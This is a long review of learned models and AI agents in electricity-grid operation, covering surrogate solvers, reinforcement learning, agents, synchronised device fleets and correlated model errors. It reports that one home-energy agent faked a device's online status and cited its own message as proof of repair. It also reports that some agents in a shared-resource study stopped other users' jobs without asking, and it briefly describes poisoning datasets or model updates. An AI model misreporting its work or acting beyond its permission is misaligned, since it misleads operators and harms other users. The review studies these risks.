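It may seem odd that adding a line, which strengthens a grid, caused more trouble than removing one. Jolotia and Pareek explain this with the matrix B from the DC approximation. Taking out a line subtracts a term from B, and adding one adds a term:

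B after an addition = B + b × a × aᵀ

where b is the strength of the new line and a records which two buses it joins. Training data with outages therefore contain the original B and weaker versions of it. Any average of these is also no stronger than the original, so a grid with an extra line lies outside everything the training covered. Neural networks are generally better at filling gaps between their examples than at going beyond them. GENCO's training included outages, while LUMINA and GridSFM trained only on intact grids, so for those two even a removal was new.

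The usual measures of quality can miss such failures. Adding a short new line left GridSFM's error in generation cost at 1.1 per cent but raised the nearest generators' breach of their reactive limits from 23 to 482 per cent of their range. LUMINA's inputs leave out the electrical properties of lines, so lengthening the lines did not change its answer. Its power mismatch, which can be checked without knowing the true answer, also stayed at 136 megawatts and so would not have alerted an operator. GridSFM still returned answers at 110 per cent of the maximum load, where no valid solution exists.

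For operators who buy similar models, a heatwave is a greater risk than a new power line. A heatwave or a freeze can push several neighbouring grids beyond the loads in their models' training data on the same afternoon, while the error from a new line would stay mostly local because the line changes only one part of one grid.

### Reinforcement learning for switching and load shedding

Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions by trial and error, almost always in a simulator. At each step the software receives the state of the grid, such as line loadings, voltages and which switches are open. It picks an action, and the simulator returns the next state and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that links states to actions, to raise the expected total:

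total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Switching is an attractive use of learned models because opening a line or rearranging the connections inside a substation can reroute power and relieve an overloaded line at little cost. But there are too many possible arrangements for any program to try them all. A substation with ten connections and two busbars (the metal bars that join them) has 512 distinct arrangements, and 20 such substations have about 10⁵⁴ combinations. A trained policy can pick out a few promising ones almost instantly.

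Whoever designs the reward makes trade-offs that staff would otherwise make. Suppose a policy loses one point for each megawatt of demand it cuts off and 50 points for each step in which a line stays overloaded. If an overload would last one step unless the policy cut 40 megawatts, the policy would cut the demand. If the overload penalty were 30 points, it would leave the line overloaded. Operators who bought the same policy would all get the same trade-off, and might not know it.

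RTE, the French transmission operator, has run the best-known tests of this approach since 2019, in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants' software controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps through changing demand, maintenance and faults. A line that stays overloaded for more than a few steps disconnects, and a blackout ends the run. One track in 2020 added an opponent that attacked lines, and a 2021 competition required the software to raise an alarm when it needed human help.

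These competitions made different methods comparable, but all the entrants used one simulator with the same simplifications. The simulator calculates a steady state for each step and leaves out what happens in the seconds between. The final collapse in Spain in April 2025 took only 24 seconds. Training only in such a simulator doesn't expose any team's policies to events that fast.

Emergency load shedding has to happen within a second or two. A person can't approve each action in that time, so a learned controller can only run in closed loop. When this is set up as reinforcement learning, the state is the last few moments of voltage readings, the action is how much demand to cut at each location, and the reward penalises both low voltage and lost supply. A report by PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists one such project, HADREC, which applies deep reinforcement learning to real-time emergency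 control. An emergency controller needs far stronger evidence of reliability than a switching adviser does, since an operator might accept an adviser that is right nine times out of ten.

Operators have mostly run their own trials on slower decisions. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has tried GridOptions, a tool that proposes several switching plans for the next day, from which staff choose. RTE and TenneT also take part in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI that assists people who run grids, railways and air traffic. In China, Diao and colleagues (2020) described a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company. It exchanged data with the control software every five minutes, and the team tested its voltage-control actions on snapshots of the real grid.

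### Language-model agents that run grid software

A language-model agent is a language model connected to other programs. It breaks a request into steps, runs a program, reads the result and chooses the next step. In most agents designed for grids, a conventional solver does the calculations.

Experimental evidence supports this division of labour. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, gave the same electric-vehicle charging problem to a language model alone and to an agent that called an optimisation program. The agent matched the best possible schedule, while the language model alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as the agent did.

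In *PFAgent*, She, Chen and colleagues (2026) present an open-source agent for power-flow studies, built around the free grid simulator ANDES. An engineer might, for example, ask it to raise demand at one bus of a 14-bus test grid by 20 per cent, test the loss of each line and list the lowest voltages.

1. Pattern-matching software classifies the message as a request for a calculation, identifies the grid file and notes the two tasks, a change of load and an N-1 study.
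2. PFAgent gathers material for the language model: pages of the ANDES manual, sample code, rules drawn from past failures and the actual names of the equipment in the file. Without those names, language models tend to guess them.
3. The language model writes a short Python program. For some familiar requests, PFAgent uses a ready-made template instead.
4. Two automatic checks look for faulty syntax and for wrong files or equipment names. If either finds a problem, the language model gets the error message and tries again, up to a set number of times.
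5. ANDES runs the program and calculates the voltages.
6. PFAgent returns a summary, a table of the simulator's numbers and a log that includes the code.

If the engineer then asks for another change, PFAgent keeps the earlier one unless told otherwise.

The checks can't catch every mistake. If the program raised the active power at the bus but left the reactive power unchanged, its syntax and equipment names would be correct and ANDES would find a valid solution, but the voltages would look healthier than they should. The engineer could find the mistake by reading the code, but might not read it if the answer looks plausible.

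*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested a control-room assistant on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a simulated copy fed with real measurements. The assistant chooses from a fixed list of analysis tools, and separate software blocks any action with outside effects until an operator approves it. The test had 118 tasks, including simulations, requests with several steps and deliberately misleading inputs. In 590 runs, the main language model chose the right tool 96.5 per cent of the time and completed 93.7 per cent of the tasks. At that rate, an operator who made 50 requests in a shift could expect about three failures, though everyday requests may be easier than a test that includes misleading ones.

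Fixing a problem is harder than analysing one. Rojas and colleagues gave their GridDebugAgent 39 cases in which the loss of equipment had pushed a grid outside its limits. It repaired 17 and reduced total violations by 52.3 per cent. Its suggestions could save an engineer time, but it is nowhere near ready to act alone, because it left more than half the cases unrepaired.

Other projects use similar designs. GridMind connects language models to solvers for optimal power flow and contingency analysis, and has run on standard test grids. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory developed eGridGPT to help control-room staff make decisions, and checks its output on a digital twin. Mylonas and colleagues found that the published description of eGridGPT includes human validation but no step that blocks an action until a person approves it.

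The tests are hard to compare because each team chose its own tasks and definition of success. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) found the same lack of standard tests across power systems, vehicles, computing and communications. None of the results above shows how often an agent would give harmful advice during a real emergency, when requests are hurried and the data may be wrong.

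### What operators have put to use

Machine-learning forecasts are in routine use, but the systems that calculate flows or recommend actions are mostly still in research.

| System | Where it has run | Stage | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENCO | Test grids and a year of Hydro-Québec data | Research | None, offline calculation |
| GridSFM | Test grids | Research | None, offline calculation |
| Competition controllers | RTE's simulated grids | Research | Closed loop, in simulation only |
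| GridOptions | TenneT | Trial | Staff choose the plan |
| PFAgent | Test grids | Research | An engineer reviews the results |
| GridDebugAgent | Simulated contingencies | Research | Repairs in simulation only |
| Greek grid assistant | Digital twin | Research | An operator approves actions |

The Hydro-Québec test is the strongest evidence here from a real grid. Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality* describes it as a successful validation on the utility's 1,200-bus network, using a full year of operating data. But the data were historical, and staff did not rely on the results. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, reviewed nearly 800 papers on graph-based learning for power systems, including work on control, and also found limited real-world deployment.

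Operators have been cautious about the next step. In 2024, Walter and colleagues wrote that PJM's experiments showed great potential but that it would not be realised overnight. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, a survey of 110 experts from the same year co-written by an RTE researcher, concluded that operators had to change how they organise research if they wanted to develop AI faster and still test it properly. The models have improved a great deal in the two years since, but they still need to be tested on the particular grid where they will be used.

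Public money may speed up the development of AI tools for the grid in the United States. The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to accelerate science with AI, had 297 projects in its first year, covering electricity and many other fields (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the programme funds tools for grid operations, for studies of new connections and for real-time support of operators. Arizona State University leads a project to build an AI tool for planning scenarios. Brookhaven is building GridSearch, a tool to speed up the connection of AI data centres. Planning tools like these don't control the grid, but a flawed study could leave a weakness in it for years.

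### Different products, one base model

Operators could come to depend on the same model without choosing to. GridFM is the clearest example, because anyone can download its models and training software. Enlit World's *Grid foundational models emerging* reports that Hydro-Québec plans to fine-tune the open model for its own uses, and that the British operator SSEN Transmission and a Swiss system operator have contributed to the work. Brookhaven's GridSearch also builds on GridFM. The GridFM working group has more than 380 members from over 120 organisations, according to slides published by ESIG, an association of grid engineers. These organisations don't necessarily use the model, but their number shows how widely it could spread.

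Utilities could also get learned models from suppliers. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) point out that many utilities avoid machine learning because they lack the experts, data and computers. Choi and colleagues expect developers to train large models and share them with customers, who adapt them with little effort. The United States has about 140 main and backup transmission control centres, so a few suppliers could serve most of them.

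The common part may be even harder to see with language-model agents. Two companies can sell assistants with different names, screens and tools that both send requests to the same commercial language model. A change to that model could alter both products suddenly and at the same time. An operator can avoid this, and keep sensitive grid data in-house, by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers, but neighbouring operators may download the same model.

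PFAgent also stores lessons from past failures as rules, and users can merge rules from different sources. Merging would help other users avoid the same failures, but it would also spread any wrong rules.

Even separately trained models can have a lot in common. Puech and colleagues could find only about 50 suitable grids in PGLib, a public library that many researchers use. GridFM's data generator can vary demand according to ERCOT's hourly load in 2025, so a model for a grid in Europe could learn the daily pattern of demand in Texas. Operators can supply their own load data instead, and those with the staff to do it probably should.

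Fine-tuning on local data removes some of the common error, as GENCO's results on the 118-bus grid show, but it may not help in conditions missing from both the original and the local training data. When Jolotia and Pareek lengthened the lines on that grid, a version of GENCO trained from scratch did about as badly as one that started from the common base. Both had learned from the same kind of data, in which line properties varied by no more than 20 per cent. An operator who wants to avoid making the same mistakes as a neighbour therefore needs a different model and either different training conditions or a conventional solver to check the answer.

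## Batteries, chargers, inverters and data centres that react in the same way

Much of the equipment that feeds power into a grid or draws it out, such as home batteries, car chargers and solar plants, runs on its own software outside the control room. Most of these devices are individually too small for a grid operator to notice. A home car charger in Germany draws about 11 kilowatts, but if 136,000 of them started at the same moment, demand would rise by about 1,500 megawatts, more than most power stations produce. Devices can act together like this if they run the same program, have the same settings or respond to the same price.

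### A fleet of chargers and one price

Suppose 100,000 chargers of 10 kilowatts each follow an electricity price that changes every five minutes. When none of them is running, the price is €40 per megawatt-hour, and every 100 megawatts of charging adds €4. Each charger runs whenever the latest price is below €60.

When the price is €40, all the chargers start and demand jumps by 1,000 megawatts. This raises the next price to €80, so they all stop, the price drops back to €40, and they all start again. The price would stay at €60 if only half of them ran, but that never happens because every charger applies the same rule to the same price. On a grid where 1,000 megawatts shifts the frequency by 0.1 hertz, each jump would cause a shift of that size, and batteries programmed to respond to frequency would then react together too.

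Now suppose each charger waits a random time and rechecks the price before it starts or stops, so that only a fifth of them decide in any interval.

| Interval | All decide at once | Price | A random fifth decide | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 MW | €40 | 0 MW | €40 |
| 1 | 1,000 MW | €80 | 200 MW | €48 |
| 2 | 0 MW | €40 | 360 MW | €54 |
| 3 | 1,000 MW | €80 | 488 MW | €60 (just under) |
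| 4 | 0 MW | €40 | 590 MW | €64 |
| 5 | 1,000 MW | €80 | 472 MW | €59 |

With random delays, charging ends up moving between about 444 and 556 megawatts. In general, if F is the power of the whole fleet and q is the share of chargers that decide in each interval:

final swing = F × q ÷ (2 − q)

At q = 1 the swing is the full 1,000 megawatts. At one-fifth it is 111 megawatts, and at one-twentieth it is 26.

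The chargers must check the price again after waiting. If they started regardless of the price, all 1,000 megawatts would still come on, only more gradually. That would give power plants time to raise their output, but it would not lower the peak.

Giving the chargers different price limits also helps, provided the limits are spread widely enough. If each €1 rise in price delays k megawatts of charging, each swing is 0.04 × k times the size of the last. Spreading the limits evenly over €50 gives k = 20, so each swing is a fifth smaller than the one before. Spreading them over only €25 gives k = 40, and the swings grow until the whole fleet is once again switching on and off together.

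### Do real prices spread the load?

Most households on a variable tariff don't see a new price every five minutes. In Germany, for example, an auction sets the prices for each hour of the next day. That removes the five-minute loop, but the cheapest hour is still the same for every car.

Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, simulated 100 German households that share one local transformer. Their combined demand peaked at 143 kilowatts before any of them had a car that charged when electricity was cheap. Fifty cars charging at full power could draw 550 kilowatts. When prices did not respond to charging, those fifty cars raised the peak by 260 per cent, even after allowing for the extra electricity they used over the year. The increase was only 5 per cent when cheap hours became more expensive as cars across the country charged in them. Hirth found that 34 of 38 earlier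 simulations had left out this effect.

Hirth found an even more favourable result for home batteries in *The overlooked price feedback* (2026). When half of households owned a battery, fixed prices raised the local peak by 83 per cent, while responsive prices lowered it by 6 per cent.

These results depend on electricity suppliers predicting how their customers' devices will respond and bidding in the auction accordingly. Suppliers have a reason to do this, because one that ignores the response has to buy the missing power later, often at a bad price. But Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that suppliers don't yet do this for electric cars. With large fleets of identical batteries, the prediction also becomes unstable. If several hours cost the same, a tiny difference can make every battery charge in the same one. Suppliers who expect this will bid more for that hour, which makes it the most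 expensive, and the batteries switch to another hour.

Field data are less reassuring than the simulations. Five of the six real-world studies of car charging in Hirth's review found a new local peak. In a British trial with 708 home batteries, customers had a fixed cheap period from 2 to 5 a.m., so the price could not rise when all the batteries started at once. Imports from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent above the old evening peak. Several researchers have proposed giving customers cheap periods that start at different times, which works much like a random delay.

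A national price can't protect a street where electric car ownership is far above average, because charging on that street barely affects the national market. For the bulk power system, Hirth's argument is fairly convincing as long as prices can respond and somebody predicts how devices will respond together. It is much weaker for sudden changes within the hour, after the day-ahead price has been set.

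### Trading software and charging platforms

Many owners let a company control their devices. A virtual power plant is a group of small batteries, chargers or other devices that a company runs together and offers to the market as a single plant. On similar charging platforms, the supplier chooses when a car charges, and the owner gets free or discounted electricity. Examples include Intelligent Octopus Go and Charge Anytime in Britain, and Jedlix in the Netherlands and France.

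A platform can prevent the crowding in the charger example by assigning cars to different hours. But it also puts the whole fleet under one program, so a faulty update or a wrong price could make every car start or stop charging at once.

Battery-trading software responds to faster signals. In much of Europe, companies that trade electricity must settle any difference between their planned and actual positions for each quarter-hour. The settlement price is usually high when the grid is short of power and low when it has too much. A company with batteries can therefore earn money by departing from its plan in the direction that helps the grid, which traders call passive balancing. The Dutch company Zonneplan has based its home-battery business on this, according to *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, a Delft thesis.

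Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, see benefits in passive balancing. Batteries that can't take part in the formal reserve market can still help, and they may respond before the grid operator has to call on expensive reserves. The risk is that they all respond at once and overcorrect. Suppose a grid is 300 megawatts short and five trading programs, each with 200 megawatts of batteries, receive that figure at the same time. If all five discharge at full power, the shortage becomes a surplus of 700 megawatts. A grid operator that buys reserve directly avoids this by telling each supplier how much to deliver. Banning passive balancing would not remove the problem, because Tolstrup and colleagues found that companies do it even where the rules forbid it.

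The clearest figures on how much power depends on one supplier are for inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that two Chinese manufacturers, Huawei and Sungrow, accounted for more than half of world shipments in 2023. Comparable figures for charging and battery-trading platforms are harder to find. Home Assistant, a free smart-home program, runs in millions of homes, but its users write many of their own rules, so these homes are less likely to all react in the same way.

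Equipment from different suppliers can still behave in the same way. *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale* (Hartmann, De Din and colleagues, 2025) reports a small oscillation in the frequency of nine grids, from Iceland to Australia, that repeats exactly once a minute. The paper traces it mainly to backup batteries for computers and other sensitive equipment. On a German research campus, these batteries tested themselves every minute, and in two of the three buildings studied closely, power use peaked just after the minute began. On Mallorca, the pattern appeared only after large batteries were installed in 2024.

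Each test uses very little power, but computers set their clocks by the same internet time signal, so tests in many places can coincide. In the Nordic grid, the pattern regularly exceeds 0.01 hertz and triggers reserves. Hartmann and colleagues attribute its growth in Britain mostly to the loss of heavy spinning generators, which used to smooth out these disturbances. Starting each battery's test at a random time would probably remove most of the pattern at almost no cost.

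### Shared settings that removed large blocks of power

Much larger disturbances have occurred when devices protected themselves in the same way. AI caused none of the events below; the equipment followed fixed settings, most of which engineers had chosen for sensible reasons.

| Event | Trigger | Shared behaviour | Power lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Cut fire, California, 16 August 2016 | Smoke caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line | Inverters disconnected after a false frequency reading or paused when voltage was low | Nearly 1,200 MW of solar | Frequency dipped to 59.87 Hz, no blackout |
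| Odessa, Texas, 9 May 2021 | A surge arrester failed at a gas plant | Inverters lost step with the grid's voltage or disconnected when it was high | 1,112 MW of solar, about 230 MW of gas and wind | Frequency dipped to 59.82 Hz, no blackout |
| Odessa, Texas, 4 June 2022 | A similar failure in the same area | Inverters disconnected because of high current, high voltage or a sudden shift in the voltage wave | 1,711 MW of solar, 844 MW from conventional plants | Frequency dipped to 59.7 Hz, no blackout |
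| Northern Virginia, 10 July 2024 | A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line | Data centres switched to backup power after three voltage dips in a minute | About 1,500 MW of demand | Frequency and voltage rose, and operators corrected the voltage |

In the Blue Cut fire, relays correctly cleared the short circuit in about 0.04 seconds. But the short circuit had distorted the voltage wave, which led many inverters to calculate a frequency below 57 hertz and disconnect at once, although the real frequency had barely changed. NERC's investigation attributed about 700 megawatts of the loss to this error. Most of the rest came from inverters that stopped supplying current whenever the voltage fell below 90 per cent of normal. The solar plants had inverters from ten manufacturers, so buying from several suppliers would not have prevented the loss. A longer delay before disconnecting fixed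 the frequency problem, because the false reading lasted only a moment.

The Odessa events had a wider mix of causes. In 2021 the largest cause was a failure of the phase-locked loop, the software that keeps an inverter in step with the grid's alternating voltage. Some of the plants that lost output were as far as 200 miles from the fault. A year later the combined loss was 2,555 megawatts, close to the largest sudden loss the Texas grid had to be prepared for, which was 2,750 megawatts. Investigators had described many of the weaknesses after the first event, but they remained uncorrected at too many plants.

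In Virginia, the disturbance was a loss of demand. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid's voltage drops. After three dips in a minute, many stay on backup power until staff reconnect them, which protects their computers from an unreliable supply. The utility's line had automatic reclosing, which reconnects a line after a fault in case the cause has gone. It made three attempts from each end of the line, two of them at the same time. Because the fault was permanent, the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds.

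The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected from the grid at that moment and did not return for hours, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Both settings were reasonable on their own, since reclosing often restores a line quickly and a data centre has good reason to disconnect from a grid that keeps faltering. Together they turned the failure of one small component into a loss of demand larger than the output of most power plants. NERC points out that planners had long prepared for a sudden loss of generation, but not for losing this much demand at once.

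The same area lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand again on 17 February 2025, and much more on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected. The voltage then rose, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM reported that demand across its grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, and the grid suffered no significant harm.

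NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) reports that planning studies had not predicted the many losses of this kind that NERC has analysed in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022. A study that removes one line from a simulated grid will miss the problem unless it also includes the data centres' settings. FERC has since ordered NERC to write standards for these loads. With a fleet of AI-controlled devices, an operator would similarly need to know how they respond to a voltage dip or a price change, but a learned controller's response may not be written down as a setting.

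### Language-model agents that manage homes

Language models could make household devices more flexible than fixed rules do. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) tests an agent that schedules household loads, using five language models. But *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) warns that automated scheduling may just move the peak in demand to another hour.

*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested nine language models as agents running a simulated home in Home Assistant through power cuts. The agents had four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none. They had to charge the car before the power cut, keep important devices running during it, and restore everything afterwards. Each model was tested on 15 variations of each case with two versions of the instructions, for a total of 810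 runs.

With the original instructions, the best model repaired 96 per cent of the faults and the worst 20 per cent. Some mistakes were dangerous. One agent turned off the fridge, although it was labelled as critical. Another could not reconnect a television plug, so it sent a message that marked the plug as online and then used that message as proof that the repair had worked. An operator of a grid or virtual power plant who relied on such reports could believe that power was available when it was not.

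An optimisation program also rewrote the instructions to improve the agents' performance. With the new instructions, six of the nine models kept more charge in the car but supplied less of the power that critical devices needed. For qwen3.8-27b, otherwise one of the best models, the share of that need it met fell from 84 to 62 per cent. Models from different companies can therefore change in the same direction when they receive the same kind of instructions, and an app developer could send new instructions to every customer overnight.

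Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested one home at a time, so their results don't show what a neighbourhood would do. With four hours' warning, charging at the normal rate added about 20 per cent of the car's battery capacity, while the best agents raised the rate and added about 40 per cent. By a rough calculation, if 100,000 homes with 60-kilowatt-hour cars all charged at the higher rate after one storm warning, they would draw about 600 megawatts for four hours, twice as much as at the normal rate. Agents that prepared each home better would therefore add more demand just before the storm.

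### Agents that share a limited resource

Some experiments outside the electricity sector do test many agents at once. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents built on one GPT model chose between two identical roads every day. When the agents knew only their own recent travel times, nearly all of them changed roads every morning, much like the chargers in the example. The average trip took 96 minutes, compared with 60 if they had split evenly.

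A daily tip about which road had been less crowded cut the average to 64 minutes. But when the tip came with a warning that other drivers might follow it, about 96 per cent of the agents crowded onto one road and the average rose to 95 minutes. Groups of people given the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split between the roads. Two other families of models responded to the warning in the same direction but did not get stuck on one road, so the effect depends partly on the model.

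A later experiment, reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), tested something close to a random delay. Nine agents had jobs to run on two servers, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. After learning that the larger server was working again, all nine agents built on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in all 24 trials, so six jobs finished when eight could have. In tests with two other models, when each agent was given a different number but not told how to use it, the requests spread out and more jobs finished. This is encouraging for chargers, since unique numbers are easy to assign. A programmed random delay would still be more dependable, because it doesn't rely on how a language model interprets the number.

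Letting the agents talk to one another is a less reliable remedy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes. It tested up to five models and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

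In the computing task, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and the budget was too small to run all their jobs. The table shows the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can talk | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't talk | 7% | 2% |

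Larger teams often did worse because many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message one another arranged 69.5 per cent of urgent appointments successfully, compared with 81 per cent for agents that could not, although both groups could read shared notes.

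None of these settings involved electricity, and many of the failures came from inaction or poor priorities, whereas chargers cause problems by all acting at once. The comparison fits best where households share a transformer too small to charge all their cars at the same time. If each car's agent has information only about its owner's needs, nobody decides which car should wait.

Clear instructions or a leader fixed much of the problem. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. In the computing task, adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. Teams of four or eight beat the coordinator if the leader was also told to rank jobs by value. For car charging, a platform or the local network company could act as the leader, setting priorities and spreading the load, but a mistake in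 its instructions would affect every car that followed them.

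## Why separate AI models make the same mistakes

During the Blue Cut fire, many inverters misread the same distorted voltage in the same way, although they came from ten manufacturers. AI models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Most of the evidence comes from language models and from computer programs that people or AI wrote independently. A few studies have looked at electricity forecasts.

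### What different models can share

Models fine-tuned from the same foundation model may all keep its flaws. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) tested this by fine-tuning each of a range of image models on four sets of pictures, such as satellite photographs and handwritten digits, and each of a range of language models on four sets of text. Image models that did well on one set generally did well on the others. So did language models, although their results on sorting news articles by topic were less closely related to their other results. A weak foundation model therefore tends to produce weak fine-tuned models. But Li and colleagues compared average error rates, so their results don't show whether two fine-tuned models would fail at the same time.

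Buyers can't always tell that two products have a common base. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared Google's text-unicorn with Writer's palmyra-x-v3. When both models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

Models with different bases can still learn from the same data. ENTSO-E's public data platform is a convenient source for modelling European grids, but *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) explains that the platform's Dutch figures include only what the grid operator TenneT meters itself. TenneT's meters cover about 1 per cent of the country's solar capacity. On a sunny midday, the platform shows demand of about 6 gigawatts when Dutch customers are using about 17, because it leaves out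 the demand that local solar panels meet. Two developers who both mistook the lower figure for total demand would make the same error, whatever kind of model they trained.

Shared training data can also lack a rare kind of case. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically that every model trained on those data may then fail on such cases. Retraining from a different random starting point doesn't help, because the data still lack them. Suppose a severe freeze occurs on one day in 3,650, or about once in ten years. The chance that ten years of data contain no such day is about 37 per cent. If ten operators had independent sets of data, the chance that all ten sets lacked a freeze would be about 1 in 22,000. If they all train on one set, the chance that none of them has data on a freeze is still 37 per cent. For neighbouring operators with their own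 records, the chance is somewhere in between, because a mild decade in one area is usually mild next door too.

Similar training methods also produce similar errors. Li and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict house prices in California. The errors of two methods that use decision trees were strongly correlated, and so were those of two neural networks. They then trained eight versions of one tree model, leaving out a different input each time. The versions' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, most strongly among those that kept location and income, the best predictors. Temperature is a similarly important input in demand forecasting, so two models that use the same temperature forecast may behave alike even if their other inputs differ.

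Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists six things that two AI systems can have in common, from training data and base model to the software around them. Choosing a different vendor changes only some of them. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) likewise argues that insurers gain little from using several vendors if all the vendors rely on one foundation model. Sharing a model also has a benefit, because when the developer fixes a defect, every customer who installs the new version gets the fix.

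### One update for every customer

A supplier can also send a new fault to all its customers at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. According to the company's analysis, the file made the software check a 21st input when it had only 20, so the software read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day because they all used Falcon.

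Some of those customers had chosen to delay installing new versions of Falcon as a precaution. This did not protect them, because the delay applied to the software and not to its configuration files. CrowdStrike had also checked the file automatically before release, but the checking program had a bug.

Installing updates slowly is also risky, since attackers can exploit a known flaw on every machine that still has it. This dilemma drew attention in November 2026, after a week of outages at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, reported no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. But AI had found so many software flaws that organisations were racing to patch them, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's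 outage to such patching. If grid operators rush to install the same patch, a fault in it could disrupt all of them at once.

A bad update to an AI model might be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers. The updated model would keep producing forecasts or advice, but with a different pattern of errors. Two models that used to fail independently may start failing together after one is updated, so Ghanem recommends measuring their common failures again after every update. The first International AI Safety Report, published by a panel of experts in January 2025, warned that a flaw in one of a few widely used AI systems could cause simultaneous failures across critical sectors.

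An attacker could use the same channels. One poisoned dataset or compromised update could reach every user of a model, and might bias its output too slightly for any single user to find suspicious. Ghanem cites earlier research showing that it is practical and fairly cheap to poison the huge datasets developers collect from the web. A grid operator's own measurements are harder to reach, but an operator who fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean local data still depends on whatever went into the original.

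### Programs written separately

Engineers had early evidence that teams working separately can still make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, the vote will almost always be right.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for an imaginary missile-defence system, without communicating with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and found that the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would have. A later analysis traced most of the common failures to a few kinds of mistake, particularly in geometry.

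In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They made 69 attempts using different combinations of 23 language models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 passed a preliminary test of 200 cases. They then tested those 48 programs on a million inputs, and 27 made no mistakes. But on 429 inputs at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The 21 faulty programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

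Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. The specification asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that would contain them. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

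Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per program to 131 per group across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, compared with 419 for the worst group. Most of the remaining failures were common ones, which a vote can't correct when two of the three programs have the same fault.

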